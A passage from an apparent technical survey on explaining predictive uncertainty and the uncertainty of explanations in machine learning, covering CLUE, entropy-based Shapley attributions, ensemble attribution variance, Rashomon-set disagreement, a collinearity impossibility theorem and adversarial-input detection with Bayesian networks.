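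Explaining why a model made a prediction is different from explaining why it is uncertain about it. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) argues that when a model is very uncertain, it is better to explain the uncertainty than the prediction. A very uncertain prediction, and any explanation of it, may depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

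### Searching for a more certain input

CLUE, the method from Antorán and colleagues, is a counterfactual search that lowers the model's uncertainty instead of changing its predicted class. Like C-CHVAE, it searches the codes of a generative model, using an encoder to turn an input into a code $z$ and a decoder $g$ to turn a code back into an input. If $U$ is the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy for a classifier, the search solves

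$$\min_z\ U\big(g(z)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert g(z)-x\rVert_1 .$$

1. Encode the uncertain input $x$ to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code, then calculate the model's uncertainty about the result and its distance from $x$.
3. Adjust the code in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat up to 35 times.
4. Decode the final code and highlight where it differs from $x$.

For example, the method may lower the uncertainty for an untidy handwritten digit by redrawing its lower part. Searching over the pixels directly also lowers the uncertainty, but often by adding what looks like noise, as an adversarial attack does.

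A change that makes the model more certain may not resolve any real ambiguity. To check this, the researchers needed data with known true uncertainty. They trained a second generative model on a real data set, drew artificial cases from it, and trained a Bayesian neural network on those cases. They could then calculate whether each explanation reduced the true uncertainty or only the network's.

They scored each method on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input, with 0 the best score and 1 the worst. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.26 for epistemic, while a single step along the uncertainty gradient scored 0.68 and 0.66. On law-school data with four features, another method, which replaces selected features with plausible values, did better than CLUE, so CLUE's search over codes seems most useful when there are many features.

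In a user study, machine learning graduate students saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, and guessed whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten students took each version of the survey. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE supplied the certain case, 62% when other people chose it, 62% when it was chosen at random and 53% when it came from the gradient step. The data had at most seven features, so the result may not extend to photographs.

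CLUE depends on its generative model. If that model is too simple to reproduce an unusual pen stroke, CLUE removes the stroke even if it did not cause any uncertainty. CLUE also returns only one change when several might reduce the uncertainty. For example, a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 can be made to look more clearly like either one. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore returns a varied set of changes, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises them for someone auditing the model.

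### Shapley values of entropy and variance

Shapley values can divide any quantity among the features, so they can divide uncertainty. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues use the value function

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big],$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of the predicted outcome. This is SHAP's value function with entropy in place of the score. The attributions add up to the entropy of this prediction minus the average entropy of all predictions.

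In the opening example, the entropy is $\ln x_2$ plus a constant, and the average of $\ln x_2$ is −1. The attribution of $x_2$ is therefore $\ln x_2+1$, and that of $x_1$ is always 0. At $x_2=1$ the attribution of $x_2$ is +1. At $x_2=0.1$ it is −1.30, so $x_2$ makes this prediction more certain than average. Because attributions are relative to the average, they can all be near zero for a very uncertain prediction if the model is equally uncertain about every input.

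Watson and colleagues also define a version in which $v(S)$ is the entropy of the outcome given only the features in $S$. In the example, $x_1$ would also receive credit, because knowing it narrows down the outcome. This version requires estimating the outcome's distribution for every subset of features, which is rarely practical.

Variance can replace entropy as the measure of uncertainty. In one test, the researchers generated outcomes whose mean depended on five features and whose variance depended on five others. The attributions for each quantity clustered around zero for the five features that did not affect it. In another test, they added noise to one feature in each of four data sets, and the entropy attributions identified the altered feature.

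### Several dependent outputs

A forecast may have several outputs that depend on each other, such as bicycle rentals in successive two-hour blocks. Explaining each output separately can miss a feature that affects only how they vary together. Suppose two outputs each have a variance of 1, and a feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.9. The entropy of each output stays the same, but their joint entropy falls by 0.83, because knowing one output now greatly reduces the uncertainty about the other.

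Koenen and colleagues replace the entropy in the value function with one of three quantities:

- **Marginal:** the entropy of each output $Y_t$ on its own, $H(Y_t\mid X)$.
- **Sequential:** the entropy that remains in $Y_t$ once the earlier outputs are known, $H(Y_t\mid Y_{<t},X)$.
- **Joint:** the entropy of all the outputs together, $H(Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid X)$.

For each feature, the sequential attributions add up to the joint attribution. Subtracting the joint attribution from the sum of the marginal ones gives the feature's effect on the dependence between outputs. In an artificial test, a feature that controlled only the correlation between outputs had marginal attributions of zero, but its effect showed up in the sequential attributions. For one weekend in the bicycle data, the 6 a.m. temperature reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast and made the time blocks much more dependent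 on each other.

Koenen and colleagues combined the 87 inputs of an electricity forecast into six groups, which kept the number of subsets to a manageable 64. The entropies are also hard to estimate when a model produces only sample forecasts. For the forecasting model Chronos, two estimators gave substantially different results.

### Variance of attributions across an ensemble

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) explain the prediction of each model in an ensemble with an ordinary attribution method, then measure how much each feature's attribution varies between models. For example, for three models $2x_1+w\,x_2$ with $w=-1$, 0 and 1, gradient times input at (1, 1) gives $x_1$ an attribution of 2 in every model, while the attribution of $x_2$ is -1, 0 or 1 depending on the model.

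| Model | Prediction | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1-x_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $2x_1+x_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Variance | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average prediction comes entirely from feature 1. The uncertainty comes entirely from feature 2, because the models estimate the same effect for feature 1 but different effects for feature 2.

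A harder case is an ensemble of two models, $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$. Both predict 0 at (1, 1), so the ensemble's prediction has no uncertainty there. But the models' attributions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each feature's attribution has a variance of 1. The method therefore seems to assign uncertainty to both features even though the prediction has none.

The full method also calculates how the attributions vary together. It produces a covariance matrix, which for this case is

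$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's entries add up to 0, the correct total. Bley and colleagues prove that the entries always add up to the correct total if each model's attributions add up to its prediction. The false alarm appears only when we reduce the matrix to one number per feature by keeping the diagonal. Their other summary adds up each column and gives (0, 0). Shapley values of the variance, with baseline (0, 0), also give (0, 0), because each feature raises the variance by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second.

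The diagonal is still informative. If $x_1$ rises to 2, the models predict 1 and −1, so their agreement at (1, 1) depended on the two features being equal. But if the features are equal in every real case, the models disagree only off-manifold, and the disagreement never affects a real prediction. The diagonal then measures how much the explanation varies across models, not how uncertain the prediction is.

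Despite this weakness, the diagonal did better in tests. Bley and colleagues replaced features one at a time, starting with those ranked as most uncertain, and plotted how fast the ensemble's variance fell. Averaged over seven data sets, the area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.269 for the diagonal with layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.284 for the column sums. It was 0.288 for relevance propagation applied directly to the variance and 0.303 for sampled Shapley values. The diagonal was best or tied for best on six of the seven data sets, but its lead was often small. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions between features are informative only near the original input and become misleading as more features change.

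They also trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female without pictures of people wearing glasses. On new pictures that included glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to them. After further training on the omitted pictures, the share attributed to glasses fell and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. The test used the 100 pictures with glasses whose uncertainty had fallen most, which favours the method, but it still illustrates how an explanation can indicate what data to collect.

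### Why measures of quality disagree

Löfström and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that combine explanations with uncertainty and found that evaluation was fragmented and paid little attention to users. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) proposed a common set of eight measures covering five properties. They used these measures to evaluate the diagonal method on wine-quality ratings with 11 input features and on handwritten digits. For the ensemble, they used a single network and randomly switched off neurons (dropout) or connections (dropconnect) each time it made a prediction. They tested 100 cases in each of five training runs.

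The table below shows results for the wine quality dataset with dropout. It omits two measures that differ from those in the second and last rows only in how they calculate similarity.

| Property and measure | Better | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness: entropy of the attribution | Lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Consistency: rank correlation between repeated runs | Higher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
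| Correctness: uncertainty left as top features are replaced | Lower | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Continuity: relative change after a small input change | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Conveyance: rise in rank of a feature made abnormal | Higher | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance: rank agreement with a linear approximation of dropout | Higher | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly, because both rely on random sampling and the method counts sampling noise as disagreement between models. The results on most measures matched this expectation, but SHAP had the best continuity score. Its attributions were almost uniform, with an entropy of 2.38 out of a possible 2.40, which may have left them little room to change. The choice of similarity measure also matters when attributions are nearly uniform. SHAP's consistency was 0.96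 by cosine similarity, because lists of nearly equal positive numbers have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when their order is random.

The measures also disagree because they test different things. The two conveyance measures were almost uncorrelated. One moves a feature four standard deviations from its mean, on the assumption that the feature's share of the uncertainty should grow, but a faithful attribution would not change if the model ignored that feature. The other compares the attribution with a simplified calculation of how dropout affects explanations, and that calculation may be inaccurate.

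Another problem with the correctness measure is that replacing a feature can move the input off the manifold. This should make a model more uncertain, so the test can add uncertainty when it is meant to remove it. The measure ranked the wine cases similarly whichever attribution method was used, with an average correlation of 0.82, but on the digits the correlation was only 0.04. The continuity measure is unstable because it divides by the original attribution, so a few cases with tiny attributions can dominate the average.

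Dropconnect scored better than dropout on most measures, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers applied dropout to every fully connected layer and, to save computation, applied dropconnect only to the last layer.

### A lung cancer screening example

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, use a simpler mechanism that needs only one predictive model. A decoder tries to reconstruct the patient's data from the network's internal representation. Poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty is

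$$U(x)=\sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j-\hat x_j|,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the ordinary attribution. Each term in the sum is that feature's uncertainty attribution.

In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from smoking, 0.24 from sex, 0.11 from alcohol and 0.07 from age. An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough: "We must know how much he smokes." The attribution correctly directed the oncologist to smoking, but the oncologist worked out what information was missing.

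The researchers also asked five medical experts to judge a model's classifications of blood cells. When the experts saw only an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding the explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts reported more confidence in the wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts. With five experts and nine questions, the study is too small to show how often this would happen in a hospital.

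### Explaining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately

Explaining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately would be useful because they call for different responses. Watson and colleagues do this by applying Shapley values to an ensemble's average entropy (the aleatoric part) and to the disagreement among its members (the epistemic part). Shapley values are linear, so each feature's aleatoric and epistemic attributions add up to its attribution for total uncertainty. Researchers dispute whether average entropy and disagreement actually measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

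*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites several studies that doubt whether the decomposition's two parts isolate the intended sources. For example, the epistemic part can shrink as a model gets larger, even if the training data are inadequate. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. It is 0.28 bits if every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, compared with 0.92 bits for the earlier pair of networks that were 99% sure of opposite labels.

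The paper prefers to split the variance. If $p$ is a model's probability for a class and $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where the first term on the right is aleatoric and the second epistemic. For the two opposed networks, the total of 0.25 splits into 0.01 and 0.24. This version suits the method from Bley and colleagues, which explains exactly this kind of variance. But it does not solve the problem of complete ignorance as described here, because the epistemic part is only 0.08 when every probability is equally plausible.

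Another response is to train the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) notes that standard estimates are often strongly correlated because both come from the same predictions. It gives each estimate its own parameters, training one to predict the model's errors and the other ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation without harming the predictions. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) similarly found that its epistemic estimate followed the model's errors, and that its aleatoric estimate followed disagreement between people only when the data recorded it. Separate explanations are therefore most credible when the training data contain independent evidence of ambiguity, which many data sets lack.

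Attributions may be uninformative even when the uncertainty estimates are well separated. De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation*, studied a network that corrects a spacecraft's gyroscope and estimates the noise in each correction. They used integrated gradients to explain both outputs. When they simulated failing sensors, the uncertainty rose, and disagreement among five networks in an ensemble distinguished normal from faulty conditions better than the noise estimate did. But the attributions stayed largely the same, so they would be little help in finding the fault.

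Some uncertainty fits neither category well. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds a third category, specification uncertainty, for doubt that would disappear if someone clarified an ambiguous input. An earlier method counted this as aleatoric. The smoker's case is similar. More records with the same yes-or-no question would not remove the doubt, so it is aleatoric by the usual definition. But asking the patient how much he smokes might remove it.

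## How uncertain an explanation is

A prediction can have high confidence even when its explanation is uncertain. If a bank repeated an attribution with new random samples, retrained its model or switched to another method, a different feature might rank as most important. Explanation uncertainty is how much the explanation varies across such changes.

| Source | Why the explanation varies | What removes the variation |
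|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in LIME and SHAP | Each run queries the model on different altered inputs | More samples, or an exact calculation, which is fast for models built from decision trees |
| Retraining | A new random start leads to different parameters | Averaging over many models reduces it; more work on one model does not |
| Reference point | Each baseline sets up a different comparison | A stated choice of baseline |
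| Method | Each method defines a feature's share differently | A stated choice of question |

Sampling and retraining are both random, so their effects on the attribution $\phi_i$ can be separated. If $f$ is a randomly trained model,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi_i\mid f)\big]}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i\mid f]\big)}_{\text{retraining}}.$$

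Suppose an attribution has a standard deviation of 0.1 from sampling on any one model and 0.4 from retraining the model. The total variance is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Taking 100 times as many samples cuts the sampling variance to 0.0001 but leaves the retraining variance at 0.16.

The uncertainty from choosing a baseline and method is not random, so more computation does not remove it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide $\min(x_1,x_2)$ between the two inputs differently, even when both are computed exactly. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites research in which LIME, SHAP and gradient methods gave substantially different attributions for the same trained model, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreement. The paper itself studies the choice of model type. A tree-based model and a linear model can classify a person identically but imply different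 advice about what that person should change.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), mostly by the researchers who had built models to fool LIME and SHAP, introduced versions of both methods that attach an interval to each attribution. BayesLIME treats the local linear model as a statistical regression:

$$f(z)=\phi\cdot z'+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

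As in LIME, $z$ is an altered input, described by $z'$ and weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. The term $\epsilon$ is the linear model's error. BayesLIME starts with a broad probability distribution over $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$ and updates it using the outputs of the model being explained. The updated distribution gives a most likely value for each attribution and a range that should contain the true value with, say, 95% probability. BayesSHAP does the same with the weights that make the regression return Shapley values.

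In tests, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP, depending on the data set. But the "true value" was the same method's output with 10,000 samples. The intervals therefore predict fairly well what the method would return with many more samples, but these results don't show whether that output describes the model accurately.

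The paper proves that as the number of samples grows, the interval's width shrinks to zero while the linear model's error remains. For example, let $f(x)=x^2$ and explain the prediction at $x=0$ with samples from a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. The best-fitting line is flat because the curve rises equally on both sides. With enough samples, BayesLIME gives an attribution of 0 with a very narrow interval, although $x$ alone determines the score.

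Checking the estimated size of $\epsilon$ gives some protection. In this example its standard deviation is 1.41, as large as that of the score itself, which shows that the line explains none of the score's variation. The interval alone does not reveal this. Even as a measure of sampling error, a standard calculation makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be here, because the regression treats the curve's departure from the line as random noise of constant size.

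BayesSHAP estimates Shapley values, which do not require the model to be linear, so more samples bring the estimate closer to the exact values. But those values depend on how the software fills in missing features, and BayesSHAP's interval does not account for that choice. If the software creates unrealistic inputs, more samples narrow the interval around an attribution determined by the model's off-manifold behaviour.

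### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

For deep networks, the spread of attributions across an ensemble shows how much an explanation varies with retraining. Bley and colleagues measure this spread with the diagonal of the attributions' covariance matrix. A Bayesian neural network gives a similar spread from one training run, because each draw from its distribution over parameters has its own attribution. Dropout approximates this with less computation.

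Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, train an ensemble of explainers without changing the original model. They first measure how much the model's loss rises when they mask each feature, then train a second network to predict these increases. They repeat the second step on random resamples of the training data to get many explainers. The median of the explainers' outputs is the attribution, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is its uncertainty interval.

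They tested the intervals on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. For each of 100 images, they compared the width of a pixel's interval with the error in its rank, judged by the effect of masking that pixel. Even with five explainers, the widths tracked the errors significantly better than random numbers did, and with 100 they did better still. This comparison is stronger evidence than agreement with a longer run of the same method. However, the test covered only the most important 2.5% of pixels, and the intervals do not include the effect of retraining the classifier.

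Löfström and colleagues found that calibration methods, including conformal prediction, became more common from 2024, appearing in 8 of the 28 papers from then on. The guarantees these methods provide usually apply to the prediction rather than to its explanation. A conformal interval for an attribution would need held-out cases with known correct attributions, which rarely exist outside synthetic data.

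### Models that predict alike and explain differently

In the line example, where the two features are always equal, the models $f(x)=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ all make the same predictions for real cases. Three of them have the following attributions at (1, 1):

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $c=-0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
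| $c=-1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A dishonest owner could choose $c$ deliberately, but in ordinary training the random starting weights determine it. Suppose gradient descent fits the weights $(w_1,w_2)$ to data in which the outcome equals $x_1$. Because the two features are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Training stops when the weights add up to 1. If the starting weights are (0.3, −0.1), the final weights are (0.7, 0.3). If they are (−0.1, 0.3), the final weights are (0.3, 0.7), which reverses the order of importance of the features. Starting from (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5).

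The Rashomon set contains the models that perform almost as well as the best one, and is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as all models whose loss is within a chosen relative tolerance of the best observed loss. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared such models' attributions using gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion, which hides parts of the input. Changing only the random starting weights often produced markedly different attributions. Including less accurate models hardly changed how well the explanations agreed, especially for images, so requiring higher accuracy is unlikely to eliminate the disagreement.

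Choices that look technical can have the same effect. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) changed only the distance measure a classifier used to compare brain scans. On MRI data from 96 people with Alzheimer's disease and 119 without, the two versions separated the groups equally well, scoring 0.825 and 0.826 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they ranked the most influential parts of the brain quite differently. Models with equal overall performance can also make different decisions about individual people, so models like these are not interchangeable in the way that the three in the table are.

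Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, ask how to tell which explanation is correct when competing models give different ones. All three rows of the table are correct as explanations of their own models, but none is evidence about the world, such as whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ causes the outcome, because the data cannot distinguish them. Marx and colleagues propose reporting a set of possible explanations. In the example, the set would run from (1, 0) to (0, 1) if $c$ could be anywhere between 0 and −1.

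### The collinearity theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have three desirable properties at once when features are collinear, meaning correlated with each other. The theorem concerns a feature's importance to a whole model, $\phi_j(f)\ge 0$, such as the average size of its SHAP values. A ranking is

- **faithful** to a model $f$ if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$;
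- **stable** if it is the same for every model that training could produce;
- **complete** if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

Stability here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, rather than when the input changes slightly. The theorem also assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a collinear group, training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ is more important and another model $f'$ in which $k$ is more important.

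The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place one of the two features first, say $j$. Because the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ first for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must place $k$ first, which contradicts stability. If the ranking places $k$ first instead, the same contradiction arises with $f$.

This argument rests on the premise that retraining can reverse the order, not on correlation. Two uncorrelated features that matter equally could also meet that premise. Caraker and colleagues support it with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and training treats all features alike, then every model that relies more on $j$ has an equally likely mirror image that relies more on $k$, so the two orders are equally likely. The theorem does not apply to training that always produces the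 same model or has a built-in preference for one feature. Gradient descent from (0, 0), for example, is exempt because it always ends in a tie.

Real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable, so how often their order reverses has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. In a test on artificial data, two retrained models disagreed about the order of a correlated pair 16% to 19% of the time, well below 50%. One likely reason is that in any finite sample, one of the two features happens to predict the outcome slightly better.

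### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different random seeds and averaging each feature's importance across them. The table shows how often two correlated features swapped order in the importance ranking in the paper's artificial data, for three levels of correlation.

| Method | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% | All |
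| One model, SHAP values from resampled data | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% | All |
| Average of 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% | All |
| Ranking only pairs whose intervals do not overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 55% |

Resampling the data for the SHAP calculation made no difference, because it deals with sampling error and doesn't change the model. Intervals like those of BayesSHAP have the same limitation.

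Averaging needs more models as the features become more alike. To keep reversals below 5%, the number of models must be at least

$$M\approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two features' average importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. In a breast cancer data set, the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei had a ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of about 0.15, which calls for roughly 120 models. With 25, their order still reversed 29.8% of the time. For two features that matter equally, $\Delta$ is zero and no number of models is enough. The honest result is then a tie, which gives up completeness. In the experiment, the averages ranked every pair anyway, since two averages are almost never exactly equal.

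Averaging explanations across models also changes what they describe. A refused loan applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision. If that model has weights (0.7, 0.3), an average of (0.5, 0.5) over models the bank never used is the wrong answer, even if it is stable. A scientist studying which features such models tend to rely on may prefer the average. Caraker and colleagues make the same distinction and suggest that people debugging a particular model use its own SHAP values, with a warning that those values may be unstable.

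The two questions become the same question if the bank makes its decisions with the ensemble. Shapley values are linear, so the average of the models' attributions equals the attribution of the averaged model. Averaging the models with $c=0$ and $c=-1$ gives the model with $c=-0.5$, for which (0.5, 0.5) is faithful. The averages in the table use absolute values, so they don't have this property. If a feature's attribution is +1 in one model and −1 in another, its average absolute value is 1, but the feature has no effect on the combined score.

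*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. It fixes in advance which concepts a model uses and how the model computes their attributions. Different training runs still produce different parameters, but their explanations at least use the same concepts.

### The model's uncertainty as a warning

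Estimating explanation uncertainty directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires many explanations of each case or many trained models. Estimating the model's epistemic uncertainty often takes much less. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) tested whether epistemic uncertainty can signal poor explanations, using four tabular data sets, photographs of tomato leaves and several types of model.

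In the clearest test, they sorted cases by uncertainty and took 50 from each third. They added slight noise to the inputs and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. On all three data sets large enough for the test, the rankings changed far more for cases from the most uncertain third than for the others.

They then estimated how much a user would gain by explaining only the less uncertain half of the cases. An explanation counts as stable if its rank agreement with the original is at least 0.7, where 1 means the same order. The shares before filtering can be calculated from the precision and recall they report.

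| Data set | Stable SHAP explanations | Average agreement: SHAP on a random forest | Average agreement: LIME on a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 65% → 74% | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Dry beans | 81% → 99.6% | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Rice | 88% → 100% | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.75 → 0.81 |

Filtering worked very well for SHAP on beans and rice and modestly for SHAP on wine, but made results slightly worse for LIME on wine. It also discarded about 40% of the stable explanations. These results may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers mixed inputs with different amounts of noise and measured uncertainty after adding it. More noise raises the uncertainty and disturbs the explanation, so part of the gain may come from recognising the noisiest inputs. The same problem affects their result for leaf photographs, where average uncertainty and average stability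 had a perfect negative correlation across seven noise levels. Any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases would show the same correlation.

Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations of uncertain cases are less faithful. They added up to ten columns of random noise per real feature to each data set, retrained the models and measured how much of the SHAP attribution went to real features rather than noise. The share that went to noise was noticeably larger in highly uncertain cases.

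This is a useful warning about the model, but it is weak evidence that the explanation is wrong. If a model has learned to use a noise column, a faithful explanation should give that column credit. The noise column's share can also rise just because the real feature is close to its average. Suppose a linear model has weight 1 on a real feature and 0.1 on a noise column, both with average zero. The attribution is exact for every input, but the noise column's share varies. When the noise is 1, it receives 5% of the total (0.1 of 2.1) if the real feature is 2, and 50% (0.1 of 0.2) if the real feature is 0.1.

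Their other test of faithfulness has a similar flaw. They replaced the most important features with typical values and found that predictions changed more in low-uncertainty cases. But attributions are often small near the decision boundary, and a faithful explanation with small attributions implies a small change. It would have been better to compare the implied change with the actual one, as the infidelity metric does.

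*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose which kind of explanation to give. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the method reports only that the model lacks training on such cases. Otherwise, it gives a SHAP attribution when aleatoric uncertainty is low and a counterfactual when it is high.

One study measured the instability of SHAP on ten tabular data sets as the largest change in the attribution relative to the change in the input, within a distance of 0.1. The rank correlation between this instability and aleatoric uncertainty ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 when uncertainty was estimated from each case's nearest neighbours, and from 0.14 to 0.56 when it was estimated with an ensemble. Excluding the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty strengthened the correlation for the neighbour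 estimate in eight data sets, and moved it from −0.31 to 0.52 on the wine data. For the ensemble, it weakened the correlation in five data sets and strengthened it in four.

The argument for counterfactuals is partly circular. Zhu and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest training example with a different label. When they estimated aleatoric uncertainty from neighbours, cases with higher uncertainty had closer counterfactuals, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.89 between uncertainty and distance. But that estimate is high precisely when nearby examples have different labels. With the ensemble's estimate, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30.

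The evidence for epistemic uncertainty is mainly two examples. The most uncertain case in a glass-type data set was an outlier on the two features that SHAP ranked highest. The most uncertain handwritten digit had a counterfactual that made no sense to a reader. Both are plausible reasons to withhold an explanation, but they do not show how often the rule would be right.

Explanations can vary widely even when predictive uncertainty is low. The three models with $c=0$, −0.5 and −1 make the same predictions on every real case, so an ensemble of them has zero epistemic uncertainty there. Yet their attributions to $x_1$ range from 0 to 1. A filter based on predictions would let all of these explanations through.

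Better evaluation would help show when to trust such filters. In the 46 papers that Löfström and colleagues surveyed, most researchers judged explanations indirectly, through the model's accuracy or through numerical stability, so they could mistake a good model for a good explanation. Few measures track how the model's uncertainty affects the explanation, separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, or check whether users' trust matches the explanation's reliability. The survey lists the type of uncertainty studied as unclear or unspecified for 10 of the papers. It leaves open whether epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty should make a user more cautious about an explanation.

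## Detecting adversarial inputs with explanations and uncertainty scores

Engineers can try to detect attacked inputs and reject them or pass them to a person, instead of making the network classify them correctly. This looks easier, because an attack that changes the prediction might leave traces elsewhere. The model's uncertainty should rise if the attacked input is off the data manifold, and the explanation should look odd if the model based its prediction on strange features. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) make the strongest version of the second claim, writing that a model with a wrong output always has a wrong saliency map too.

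### The case for Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of different parameter settings. These predictions should agree near the training data and may disagree far from it, so disagreement could expose an off-manifold attack. Early experiments seemed to support this. Rawat and colleagues reported in 2017 that uncertainty estimates helped detect attacks on handwritten digits, and Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty, estimated with dropout, helped detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs.

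Other researchers claimed that the predictions themselves were robust. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that, with unlimited data, the gradient of a Bayesian network vanishes on the data manifold, so a gradient-based attack would have no direction to follow.

One reason for doubt was that Rawat and colleagues tested only the fast gradient sign method, whose single step may leave the input close to the decision boundary, where any model is uncertain. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched directly for wrong predictions that look trustworthy:

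$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad U(x+\delta)\le U(x)$$

Here the confidence is in the wrong class and $U$ is the model's uncertainty. They ran the search on Gaussian process classifiers, Bayesian models whose uncertainty varies more smoothly than a neural network's. The search always produced a misclassified input, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 0.948. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of these inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty.

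### Three tasks and four kinds of Bayesian network

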